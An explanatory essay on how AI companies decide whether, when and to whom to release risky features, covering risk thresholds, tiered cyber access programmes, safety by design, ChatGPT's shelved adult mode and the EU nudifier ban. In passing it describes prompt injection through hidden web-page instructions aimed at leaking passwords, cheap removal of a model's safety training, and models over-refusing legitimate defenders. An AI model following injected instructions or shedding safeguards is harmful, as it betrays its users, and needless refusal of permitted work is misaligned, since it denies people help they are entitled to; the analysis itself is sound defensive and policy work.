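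That fault is similar to one of the two that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, though it may have been much milder this time. The summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved on GPT-6.1, or whether GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 had to meet the same pass mark.

### Whether a company can set its own pass mark

A company that writes its own test can also make the test easier. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it removed persuasion and planned to handle that risk through other measures, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

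The researcher's point is true, but if companies set thresholds only for dangers they can measure, even serious dangers that they can't measure will have none. Using a cloned voice to beg for money is also a form of persuasion. Google DeepMind kept harmful manipulation in the framework that METR compared, so two leading developers disagreed about whether this danger should have a threshold.

A company can also leave part of the test unwritten. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. In August 2026, when a model might have reached that level, a large training run was on hold until new requirements were in place. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping to write them, but it appears to have settled at least part of its response after the danger appeared.

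Defenders of thresholds can reply that putting a standard in writing lets people see when it is weakened. Etzioni could object to OpenAI's change to its rule on persuasion because the earlier rule was in writing. If the standard is unwritten, a team can lower it without anyone, including its own members, noticing.

The law gives this approach a little support. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe their thresholds. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. These rules make it harder for a company to have no threshold or to ignore the one it has, but the company still chooses where to set it. Barez therefore wants independent oversight of such decisions, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield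 wants governments to lead the regulation.

The objection is strongest against a company that wants to evade its own rules, and weaker in the more common case of a well-meaning team that relaxes its standards as the launch date approaches. The audiobook company can deal with that by dating its criteria, giving a copy to someone outside the team, and applying any later loosening only to the next feature, though it can tighten the criteria immediately.

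### What waiting costs the people the feature would help

While the team tests, the author who is too ill to record in a booth must keep waiting. For some features, the loss from delay is easy to measure in money. In the earlier example, the voice feature added 150 scams a year at $2,000 each, a marginal harm of $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month. A hundred authors who each save $250 a month in studio fees would together save the same amount. If the feature would save more than 100 authors that much, a month's delay costs more than the fraud it prevents.

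The victims didn't agree to this exchange, and $2,000 may matter far more to a frightened parent than $250 does to an author. Still, the example shows that holding a feature back isn't automatically the careful choice. Delay can do more harm with security tools, because defenders need them quickly.

Precise criteria help limit the harm done by waiting. Without a written pass mark, a team that wants to be "more confident" can always think of another test. The team should also decide how many failures it will accept. If the consent check fails two full rounds, for example, the company might stop waiting for a better one and launch with stock voices only. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra knowing that it would soon have another model to offer, but the audiobook company has only one voice feature, so an open-ended hold would hurt its customers more.

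The benefit of a hold also depends on what the team would do otherwise. If it would release now and add the same consent check a month later, holding the feature prevents one month of extra fraud, worth $25,000. If other work would delay the check for a year, the hold could prevent most of the $300,000. A team that has postponed such repairs before should assume it will do so again.

The case for making the feature pass the test before release is much stronger when misuse causes permanent harm than when it causes fraud losses that can be refunded, even if honest users have to wait. If someone uses the feature to make sexual images of a classmate, fixing it quickly afterward does nothing for the first victims.

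## The case for giving different users different access

A narrator might clone a voice to finish a book, and a fraudster might clone one to frighten a parent, but both upload the same kind of recording and use the feature in the same way. If the company makes one decision for all users, it has to either help both or stop both. Supporters of access tiers want the company to decide user by user, so that the narrator can clone a voice and the fraudster can use only a stock one.

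The gain from this depends on how well the company can tell honest customers from fraudsters. Suppose again that 40 of its 200,000 customers are fraudsters, and that it offers cloning only to customers who pass a check. The check stops 36 of the 40 but also shuts out a fifth of the honest customers, who lack the right documents or give up halfway. The company then keeps 80% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. The table shows what each choice is worth if full release would bring $1 million of benefit a year, leaving out the cost of the check.

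| Yearly harm from full release | Release to everyone | Release to checked customers | Hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $900,000 | $790,000 | $0 |
| $1 million | $0 | $700,000 | $0 |
| $10 million | −$9 million | −$200,000 | $0 |

The check is the best choice when full release would cause between about $220,000 and $8 million of harm. Below that range, the check prevents too little harm to justify shutting out honest customers. Above it, even the tenth of the harm that gets past the check is too much to justify release. If the check stops only half of the fraudsters, the range narrows to between $400,000 and $1.6 million.

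### What a tier can vary

A company first has to decide which customers get access. It can check their identities and ask for evidence that they need the function, such as a contract with a publisher. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a security programme that combines identity checks with legal attestations, which are formal statements by customers about their work. An attestation won't stop a determined liar, but a false one gives the company clear grounds to close the account.

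Tiers can also differ in what the feature does. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*, describes a scanning product built on one of Anthropic's restricted models. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, which people must review, but cannot freely direct the model. The audiobook company could similarly deliver cloned speech only as finished chapters of ten minutes or more. That would suit authors and inconvenience fraudsters, though a fraudster could still, with some effort, cut a sentence out of a chapter.

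Rate limits work best when they cap something that abusers need more of than honest users do. An audiobook may need ten hours of a single voice, while a fraud against a hundred families needs a hundred voices for a minute each. A cap of two new voices a month would therefore hinder the fraudster while barely affecting the audiobook's author, but a cap on minutes would mostly restrict the author.

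Where people use the feature also matters. In its own app, the audiobook company controls the screen and can make the speaker read a sentence aloud. If it sells cloning through a programming interface, which lets other firms' software call the model directly, it has to trust those firms to run the check. A third-party platform adds another company between the developer and the user. Some developers use such intermediaries deliberately. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme in which vetted security companies use OpenAI's models to protect their own customers, most of whom could never run such a model themselves.

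Finally, the company decides how long to keep records, which is the main way it controls how much of the use it can see. If it deletes each request immediately, it can only judge requests one at a time. With 30 days of records, it can notice that one account has cloned forty voices and used each for a minute. The company can also trade these settings against each other. For example, it can give a well-known publisher a higher cap because the company knows whom to call when something looks wrong.

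### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme early in 2026 for people who defend computer systems. In April it added tiers in which more verification unlocked more functions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which was then giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in force in May. It illustrates them with a request to demonstrate a published software flaw. A defender might make this request to check that a fix has worked.

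| Level | Who gets it | What it is for | Response to the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, including programming | Declines, and offers safer help such as checking which software is affected |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Finding and ranking flaws, analysing malware, checking patches | Builds the demonstration, but won't run it against a live system |
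| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group who protect critical infrastructure, under stronger verification | Authorised break-in tests and controlled checks of whether a flaw is exploitable | Builds it and runs it against a test system |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for the upper access level, mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much more capable. Approved defenders still couldn't use the programme to steal passwords, deploy malware, hide inside a network or break into other people's systems.

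The last of those limits is hard to enforce because a request to test a system looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission, but an identity check addresses only the first of these.

Vetting also makes an approved account worth stealing. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login, which prevents a fake website from capturing usable login details. Organisations could instead confirm that their single sign-on system had this protection.

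In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested how often each version would answer a set of advanced security requests. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

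The first two figures differ only slightly because Sol's training still leads it to refuse most advanced requests, even though Blue removes the filters around the model. A company can switch off a classifier for one customer in a moment, but it generally has to train another version of the model to change trained refusals. The test covered only advanced requests, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless for everyday defence.

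The list of forbidden tasks also changed. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a way around a computer's protection for stored credentials. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A tester with the owner's permission might need this, but it is close to the credential theft that the May safeguards blocked. Preventing misuse of the newer model therefore depends more on OpenAI choosing its users well. From September 1, OpenAI required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in.

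The public version of GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern that month and was limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. On November 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) says that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. At launch, an organisation needed separate approval for the model as well as membership of Daybreak Red, although OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

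### One model in two versions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched a single model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed. At first, this group consisted of the partners in Project Glasswing, who already had the earlier Mythos Preview.

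Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Honest users lose less when a company passes their flagged requests to a weaker model than when it refuses them. Suppose a classifier flags 50 requests in 1,000 sessions, and 45 of them are harmless. If the company refuses all 50, 45 users get no answer. If it passes them to a weaker model whose answers are worth 80% as much, those 45 users together lose the equivalent of nine answers. The company could then flag five times as many harmless requests before users lost as much as they would if it refused the original 45. It can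 therefore use a stricter classifier, which misses fewer dangerous requests.

The remaining five people still get an answer, but from a model that anyone could already use, so Fable 5 adds no marginal risk in their case. This works only if the weaker model was safe to release. The audiobook company could copy the idea by reading the text in a similar stock voice whenever a customer fails the consent check. An author who failed because of a bad microphone would still get a chapter, and a fraudster would not get the voice of the person they wanted to impersonate.

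Later figures suggest that the loss can be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for the November successors, which are again one model in two versions. On a test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted version 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened.

But an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests, so a novelist might never notice the safeguards while a biologist ran into them all day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently come to judge most of the blocks unnecessary.

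Vetted users are exempted only from the safeguards that would block their work. Security teams used Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. For biologists, Anthropic planned a separate programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. If a criminal took over a biologist's account, the cybersecurity safeguards would still stop them from using it to attack a bank.

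Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. Without that last condition, abusers could switch to an unmonitored platform. Anthropic uses the records to spot new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find harmless requests that the classifiers flagged. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

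The speed of the public launch deserves some scepticism. Earlier in June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* had said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model widely. Anthropic responded by making the filters deliberately broad and narrowing them later, which inconvenienced honest users at first instead of putting potential victims at greater risk.

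A government order took both versions offline within days, and Anthropic later got permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). In October it stopped selecting organisations by invitation and opened a programme that security teams can apply to join. The programme has three tiers (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*), called Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). All three include Anthropic's most capable models, so the tiers differ in what those models will do for a user. The public models still block most cybersecurity work. By late November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes.

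### Why defenders might come first

Companies usually design restrictions by asking what an abuser could do with a function. Some AI and cybersecurity researchers think companies should also ask who would use it to protect others, and give those people access first. This strategy is called differential access.

Restricting a model limits defenders more than attackers. Criminals and foreign intelligence services can wait for open models to catch up, steal better ones or build their own, while a hospital's security team that obeys the rules has none of these options. Withholding a model from everyone therefore wastes the preparation time that the UK's AI Security Institute described, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". Even released models can refuse defenders' requests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted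 new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models.

How tightly a company should restrict access to a tool depends on how dangerous the tool is. It can promote a low-risk tool to everyone and manage access to a riskier one through identity checks and monitoring. For the most dangerous tools, it can refuse access by default and either approve a handful of defenders or run the tool for them and give them the results.

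Choosing the defenders is harder. A good candidate protects many other people and can also keep a dangerous tool secure, but candidates often have only one of these qualities. A small water company may be vital to a town but have only one overworked technician, so giving it a powerful model could create a new way in for attackers. It would benefit more from a finished product that someone else operates.

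The argument fits voice cloning less well. Banks might use cloned voices to test their fraud detection, but giving an audiobook author early access doesn't protect parents from fake calls. The audiobook company can justify tiered access as a way to preserve a benefit while reducing harm, but it can't claim that each approved customer makes the public safer.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers of access for AI as a whole. Systems for learning would have limited abilities and be open to anyone, even anonymously. Systems for exploration, for use in research and development, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as the systems' abilities grow. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and every use would leave a record.

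They grade each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record combined. The highest grade decides the tier, so a developer can't get a dangerous system into the open tier by calling it educational. Autonomy has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or change how it runs, and the top two push a system towards the strictest tier.

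This rule is simple and cautious, but it would treat some features oddly. The voice cloner has modest abilities and doesn't act on its own, yet Toh and Jain consider mass communication a high-consequence field. It's unclear whether their scheme would class the cloner with a chatbot or with a system that runs a power station. A product team can borrow the principle that a feature's riskiest property decides its restrictions, but would need finer grades.

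Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers using published criteria, because nobody checks the work of a developer that grades itself. This is their biggest departure from present practice. They would also forbid publishing the weights of top-tier systems, and they cite researchers who undid the safety training of one Llama 2 model for under $200.

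### Who is left out

Vetting favours people who have credentials. An independent researcher without an employer, or a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software, may be as trustworthy as a bank's security team but have much less proof of it. At the audiobook company, the author who is too ill to record in a booth may also lack a publisher. Before setting the rules, the team should ask whether the people who need the feature most could pass the vetting. It could accept more than one kind of proof, such as earlier books or a video call.

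Large firms have an advantage even under neutral rules, since they have lawyers to fill in forms and staff to manage secure logins. They may also get access first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data, and that the AI companies now help decide who gets it. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security products, so they may be choosing which of their competitors can use their best models.

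In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support. Subsidies lower the price, but a small organisation still needs somebody to act on the results.

Help from experts seems more useful to such groups. In one project, OpenAI pairs its models with specialists who check findings and test repairs for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues found in 65 projects, and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. Those maintainers got much of the benefit without passing a check for the most permissive model. But the experts can take on only a limited number of projects, and maintainers had accepted far fewer patches than the number of issues found.

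Even people who are given access lose some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists accepting closer surveillance of their work in exchange for Claude without its filters. Security teams have good reason to dislike this, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws. A provider that stores thousands of such requests also becomes a target for attackers.

Anthropic plans to offer a system that keeps the records on the customer's own computers and runs automated monitoring on them there. Until that is ready, eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement while using Mythos 5.2. Anthropic accepts seeing less of what some users do with its most capable model because it knows who they are. This is reasonable if the vetting is good, but it leaves Anthropic fewer ways to notice when the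 vetting was wrong.

### When a government approves the customers

In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI didn't name the customers. It judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model stayed below the company's risk threshold.

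OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It described the arrangement as a temporary step towards wider release within weeks. By August it was reporting how Sol's safeguards worked in production and offering defenders a version without some of those safeguards.

Involving a government in decisions about access can help, because it can know about threats that a company can't see and has reason to care about victims who will never be customers. A company deciding alone may be tempted to approve whoever pays most. But a government can also favour its friends, and a firm it rejects can't apply to another one instead. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for places on the "trusted partner" list amid confusion about how to get on it.

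Toh and Jain also want a public body involved, but theirs would publish its criteria and grade systems on evidence, which is very different from approving 20 unnamed customers. With published criteria, a rejected applicant can find out what to change and an outsider can notice favouritism. Published criteria help at a much smaller scale too. If the audiobook company lets its sales staff decide case by case who may clone a voice, they will probably approve the largest accounts whether or not those are the safest. It would do better to publish what counts as proof and have someone outside sales hear the appeals.

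## The case for narrowing the feature or dropping it

Access tiers can't make a function acceptable if it is harmful no matter who uses it. For example, an app that turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude harms her if she hasn't agreed, even when the company knows who the customer is. An identity check would only tell the company who made the picture, and a filter that blocked every such picture would leave the company with nothing to sell. On this view, the team should remove the harmful function instead of looking for better safeguards, and shouldn't ship the feature if nothing useful remains.

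Unlike that app, most features combine a harmful function with harmless ones, so a team has to work out whether it can remove the harmful one and keep the rest.

### Safety by design

Safety by design means limiting what a product can do so that a harmful act is impossible and the team doesn't have to recognise each attempt. Suppose a photo editor receives 100,000 requests a month to undress someone in a photograph, and a filter catches 98% of them. The editor still produces 2,000 of these pictures a month, and more once abusers learn which wordings get through. If the editor doesn't accept photographs of people, it produces no such pictures, however abusers phrase their requests.

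A team can narrow a feature by removing an input. A clothing shop's try-on tool, for example, works as well on a stranger's photograph as on the customer's own. The shop could replace uploads with the phone's live camera, but somebody could still point the camera at a photograph on another screen. It would be safer to show the clothes only on invented models.

Narrowing the feature can also remove a type of output, such as realistic images. If the tool draws the customer as a cartoon, nobody will mistake the result for a real photograph. A cruel cartoon can still hurt the person it shows, but it can't serve as false evidence of what they did.

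Sometimes the danger comes from combining functions. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a report. A person's address, relatives and past activities may each reveal little on separate websites, but a tool that collects them can produce an unexpectedly full picture of that person. OpenAI kept the combination and added trained refusals, a blocklist and monitoring. A stricter design would let people research companies, laws and illnesses but never private individuals, though it would also stop a tenant from looking into a landlord. *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, from the EU's board of data protection regulators (EDPB), endorses a statement by 61 authorities worldwide that raises concerns about image generators built into social media. On those platforms, a user has the victim's photograph, the tool and an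 audience in one place.

Fourth, a team can remove one of the channels through which people use a function. It might offer the function in its own app but not through its API, where another firm's software could send thousands of requests on behalf of people the developer never sees.

Removing a capability can still protect users after other safeguards have failed. Web pages can contain hidden instructions that make a model act against its user, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI tested five text-based attacks of this kind on its deep research tool. They succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time before OpenAI added new protections, and four of the five never succeeded afterwards. OpenAI expected real attacks to be more skillful than the ones it tested, so it also prevented the tool from making up web addresses. Even if the model follows a hidden instruction, it can't leak a user's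 password by putting it in a made-up address.

Narrowing a feature can also be better than holding it back. In the earlier example, a customer check kept 80% of a $1 million yearly benefit and let through 10% of the harm. Suppose offering only stock voices would keep $300,000 of the benefit and make impersonation impossible. The check is better if full release would cause less than $5 million of harm a year. Above that, stock voices are better. If the narrower product does some good and no harm, releasing it is always better than releasing nothing.

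### Two launches with something left out

OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users show photographs to GPT-4 in September 2023. A stalker could have photographed a stranger on a train and asked who it was, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people from their faces. The limit applied to everyone, including blind people who used the model through the app Be My Eyes and had good reasons to want to know about the faces around them. Training the model to refuse also left the underlying ability in place, so the limit was only as reliable as the refusals.

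Deep research looks like a feature narrowed by channel. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in February 2025 but kept it out of the API. OpenAI's paper originally linked this decision to work on the risk that AI could persuade people on a large scale, as quoted in All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*. But OpenAI then said that the wording was wrong and that the decision was separate from the persuasion work, according to a correction in TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. The current version of the paper doesn't mention the API in connection with persuasion.

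The episode is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI restricted a channel for fear of misuse. But the paper does give a reason why the channel can matter. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for persuasion and considered it unsuitable for mass campaigns, partly because it was slow, expensive to run and subject to low rate limits. A company chooses its own rate limits, and usually sets them higher for developers than for app users. A team that counts low rate limits among its safeguards should reassess the risk before opening another channel.

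The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that OpenAI later opened its API to deep research versions of two models. A channel restriction is one of the easiest kinds of narrowing to reverse because the team doesn't have to rebuild anything.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer sexually explicit conversations to adults. He was confident that OpenAI could keep minors out, and said the plan followed the company's principle to "treat adult users like adults". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, and in March postponed it with no new date, the same week it announced it was closing its Sora video app.

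OpenAI's plan for an adult chatbot feature was already narrow. Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* reports that the feature would have covered only text, with explicit images, audio and video still banned. That removed the risk of fake nudes of real people, but three other problems remained.

One was technical. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they trained the models on material that included sexual content, the models also wrote illegal scenarios, such as incest, which proved difficult to filter out. A language model's behaviours can't be separated as cleanly as the functions in ordinary software, where a team can often add or delete one without affecting the others. A team that plans to allow one kind of content may therefore be unable to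 exclude a closely related kind.

OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. They feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments to the chatbot, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was then facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. No age check could have met the advisers' objection, because adults could come to harm by using the feature as intended, which strictly speaking isn't misuse.

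The remaining problem was that OpenAI couldn't reliably tell who was an adult. Its AI system for estimating age had an error rate of at least 10% in every published account.

Money probably mattered as well. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests this may have been the decisive objection. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that illegal images produced by xAI's chatbot Grok had alarmed investors. OpenAI faced so many objections at once that nobody outside the company can tell which would have been enough alone. The same advisers might not have persuaded the company if the feature had promised a large profit.

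OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on an adult-content mode for ChatGPT. The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### What the age-check figure means

The Decoder reports that the system misjudged minors as adults in about 12% of cases and that ChatGPT had 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would take about 12 million minors for adults. Even a 1% error rate would misclassify a million. A check adequate for a small website can therefore fail badly on a service this large.

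Many of the 12 million minors would never have looked for the mode, so the product isn't a forecast of how many would have had explicit conversations. Some might also have met a second check. The Decoder found signs in the app's code that age verification was planned for the mode, but The Next Web describes an approach that relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. The table uses assumed percentages to show how much these two unknowns matter.

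| Share of the 12 million who try the mode | Minors who get in with no second check | Minors who get in if a second check stops 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| 50% | 6 million | 600,000 |

The 12% figure may not apply to the whole user base. A 17-year-old is harder to tell from an adult than a 12-year-old is, so the figure depends on the ages of the people in the test. It could also rise after launch, because teenagers who want access will learn to write like adults, and those in the test presumably had no reason to try.

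The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% across all users, which measures something different from the 12%. Suppose a service has 900 million adults and 100 million minors, and misjudges 10% of the total. It makes 100 million mistakes, but if 95 million of those are adults taken for minors, only 5 million minors, or 5%, get through. A team needs separate error rates for adults and minors, because it can lower one by raising the other. Particle's *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* reports that OpenAI was already getting complaints from adults the system had taken for minors, and that it offered them a way to prove their age through another company.

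How much an error matters also depends on what the person gets as a result. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a more limited version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult misses these protections but still gets a ChatGPT without the adult mode. The mistake would be much worse if adult status unlocked explicit conversations.

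### Where the law has removed the choice

Companies in the EU no longer have all seven options for features that generate certain sexual material. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers acted after, among other things, users of X had Grok undress people in photographs.

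In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) give a reason to act against the tool as well as the picture. They argue that under the earlier EU rules, a victim had to find the material and report it, and by then the harm was done. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women was "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That phrase covers several kinds of result. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Others had a page with their portrait beside a link to a tool that could make such images, or just a leftover search result. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a large number of finished fakes than the one-in-six figure suggests, but the pages that pair a politician's portrait with a tool support acting against the tool.

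The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly binds providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service. It bans a system in two situations:

1. The provider intends it to make the forbidden material.
2. People can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or learns of.

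A nudifier app falls under the first rule, and a general image generator falls under the second if its provider neglects the safeguards. The regulation also binds deployers, which in EU law means people and organisations that use an AI system for anything other than purely personal purposes. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material, so an advertising agency doesn't break it by designing posters with an image generator that lacks the safeguards.

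A company can therefore keep a general image tool on the market if it takes adequate measures against misuse. The lawmakers suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, detecting abuse and letting people report misuse. They consider such measures adequate if the measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks. "Sufficiently" is open to interpretation, much like the "acceptable levels" of risk in Anthropic's framework, but a regulator can now reject the company's interpretation. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so some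 boundaries are still unsettled.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, asked in April for a narrow ban that would spare depictions of invented people and tools with adequate safeguards. The ban's final text largely does so. It excludes cartoonish bodies, nude pictures that show no identifiable person, and medical or clothing try-on tools that expose no intimate parts or have the person's consent. It doesn't mention written content, so it's not clear that it would have stopped ChatGPT's adult mode.

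It does cover audio, which the audiobook company might overlook. A customer could clone a colleague's voice and use it to perform a sexual scene in the first person, and the company could easily foresee this. It is less clear whether reading a love scene aloud counts as depicting the speaker in sexual activity. Consent also has to be specific, so a narrator who agreed to the use of their voice for a cookbook hasn't agreed to its use for erotica. The company could ask for separate consent to explicit passages, or refuse to read them in cloned voices and offer a stock voice instead. The second option is simpler and wouldn't affect most authors.

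### Whether adults should decide, and where the demand goes

Altman's principle is persuasive when the user bears the consequences. An adult who reads an explicit story about invented characters harms nobody else, and a company that refuses to provide one is deciding what adults may read. The principle doesn't justify making a nude picture of a user's neighbour, because the neighbour is also an adult and hasn't consented.

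Adult mode is a harder case because its likely harms were of both kinds. Respect for adults is a serious answer to the worry about attachment, since companies sell adults many things that some of them come to depend on, but it doesn't address the risk to minors. OpenAI's promise of research is reasonable only if some result could change its decision. A team that shelves a feature for this reason should write down what evidence would bring it back, so that the adults who wanted it can tell whether it has been delayed or refused.

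The other common objection is that people who can't get a feature from a careful company will get it from a careless one. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expects smaller, less corporate firms to take over the market for AI erotica. Their customers may get weaker privacy and poorer age checks than OpenAI would have given them.

Nudifier sites show how careless such providers can be. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. When ten sites were given a realistic AI-generated photograph of a person who doesn't exist, none rejected it because of its content, and six returned a nude for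 free. Since the ban protects only identifiable people, the test doesn't prove that the sites broke it. But sites that accept any realistic face once the user ticks a box have little way of knowing whose face it is.

These figures show that demand survives when the large companies refuse to meet it, but the objection depends on how many people switch when a particular company removes a function, which the figures don't measure. Suppose 1,000 people would use a popular photo app to undress somebody they know. The app drops the function, and those who move to a nudifier site each do twice as much harm there, perhaps because the site also publishes the pictures. Total harm then falls by a fifth if 400 people move and rises by a fifth if 600 do. Dropping the function reduces harm as long as fewer than half of them switch, or fewer than a third if the other site is three times as harmful as the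 app.

For a popular app, the share of users who switch is probably well below these limits. Someone who would tap a button in an app they already have may never look for a nudifier, and some who do look will realise that what they are doing is wrong or illegal. For adult mode the share could be much higher, because explicit text is legal and easy to find, and most adults wouldn't hesitate to look for it.

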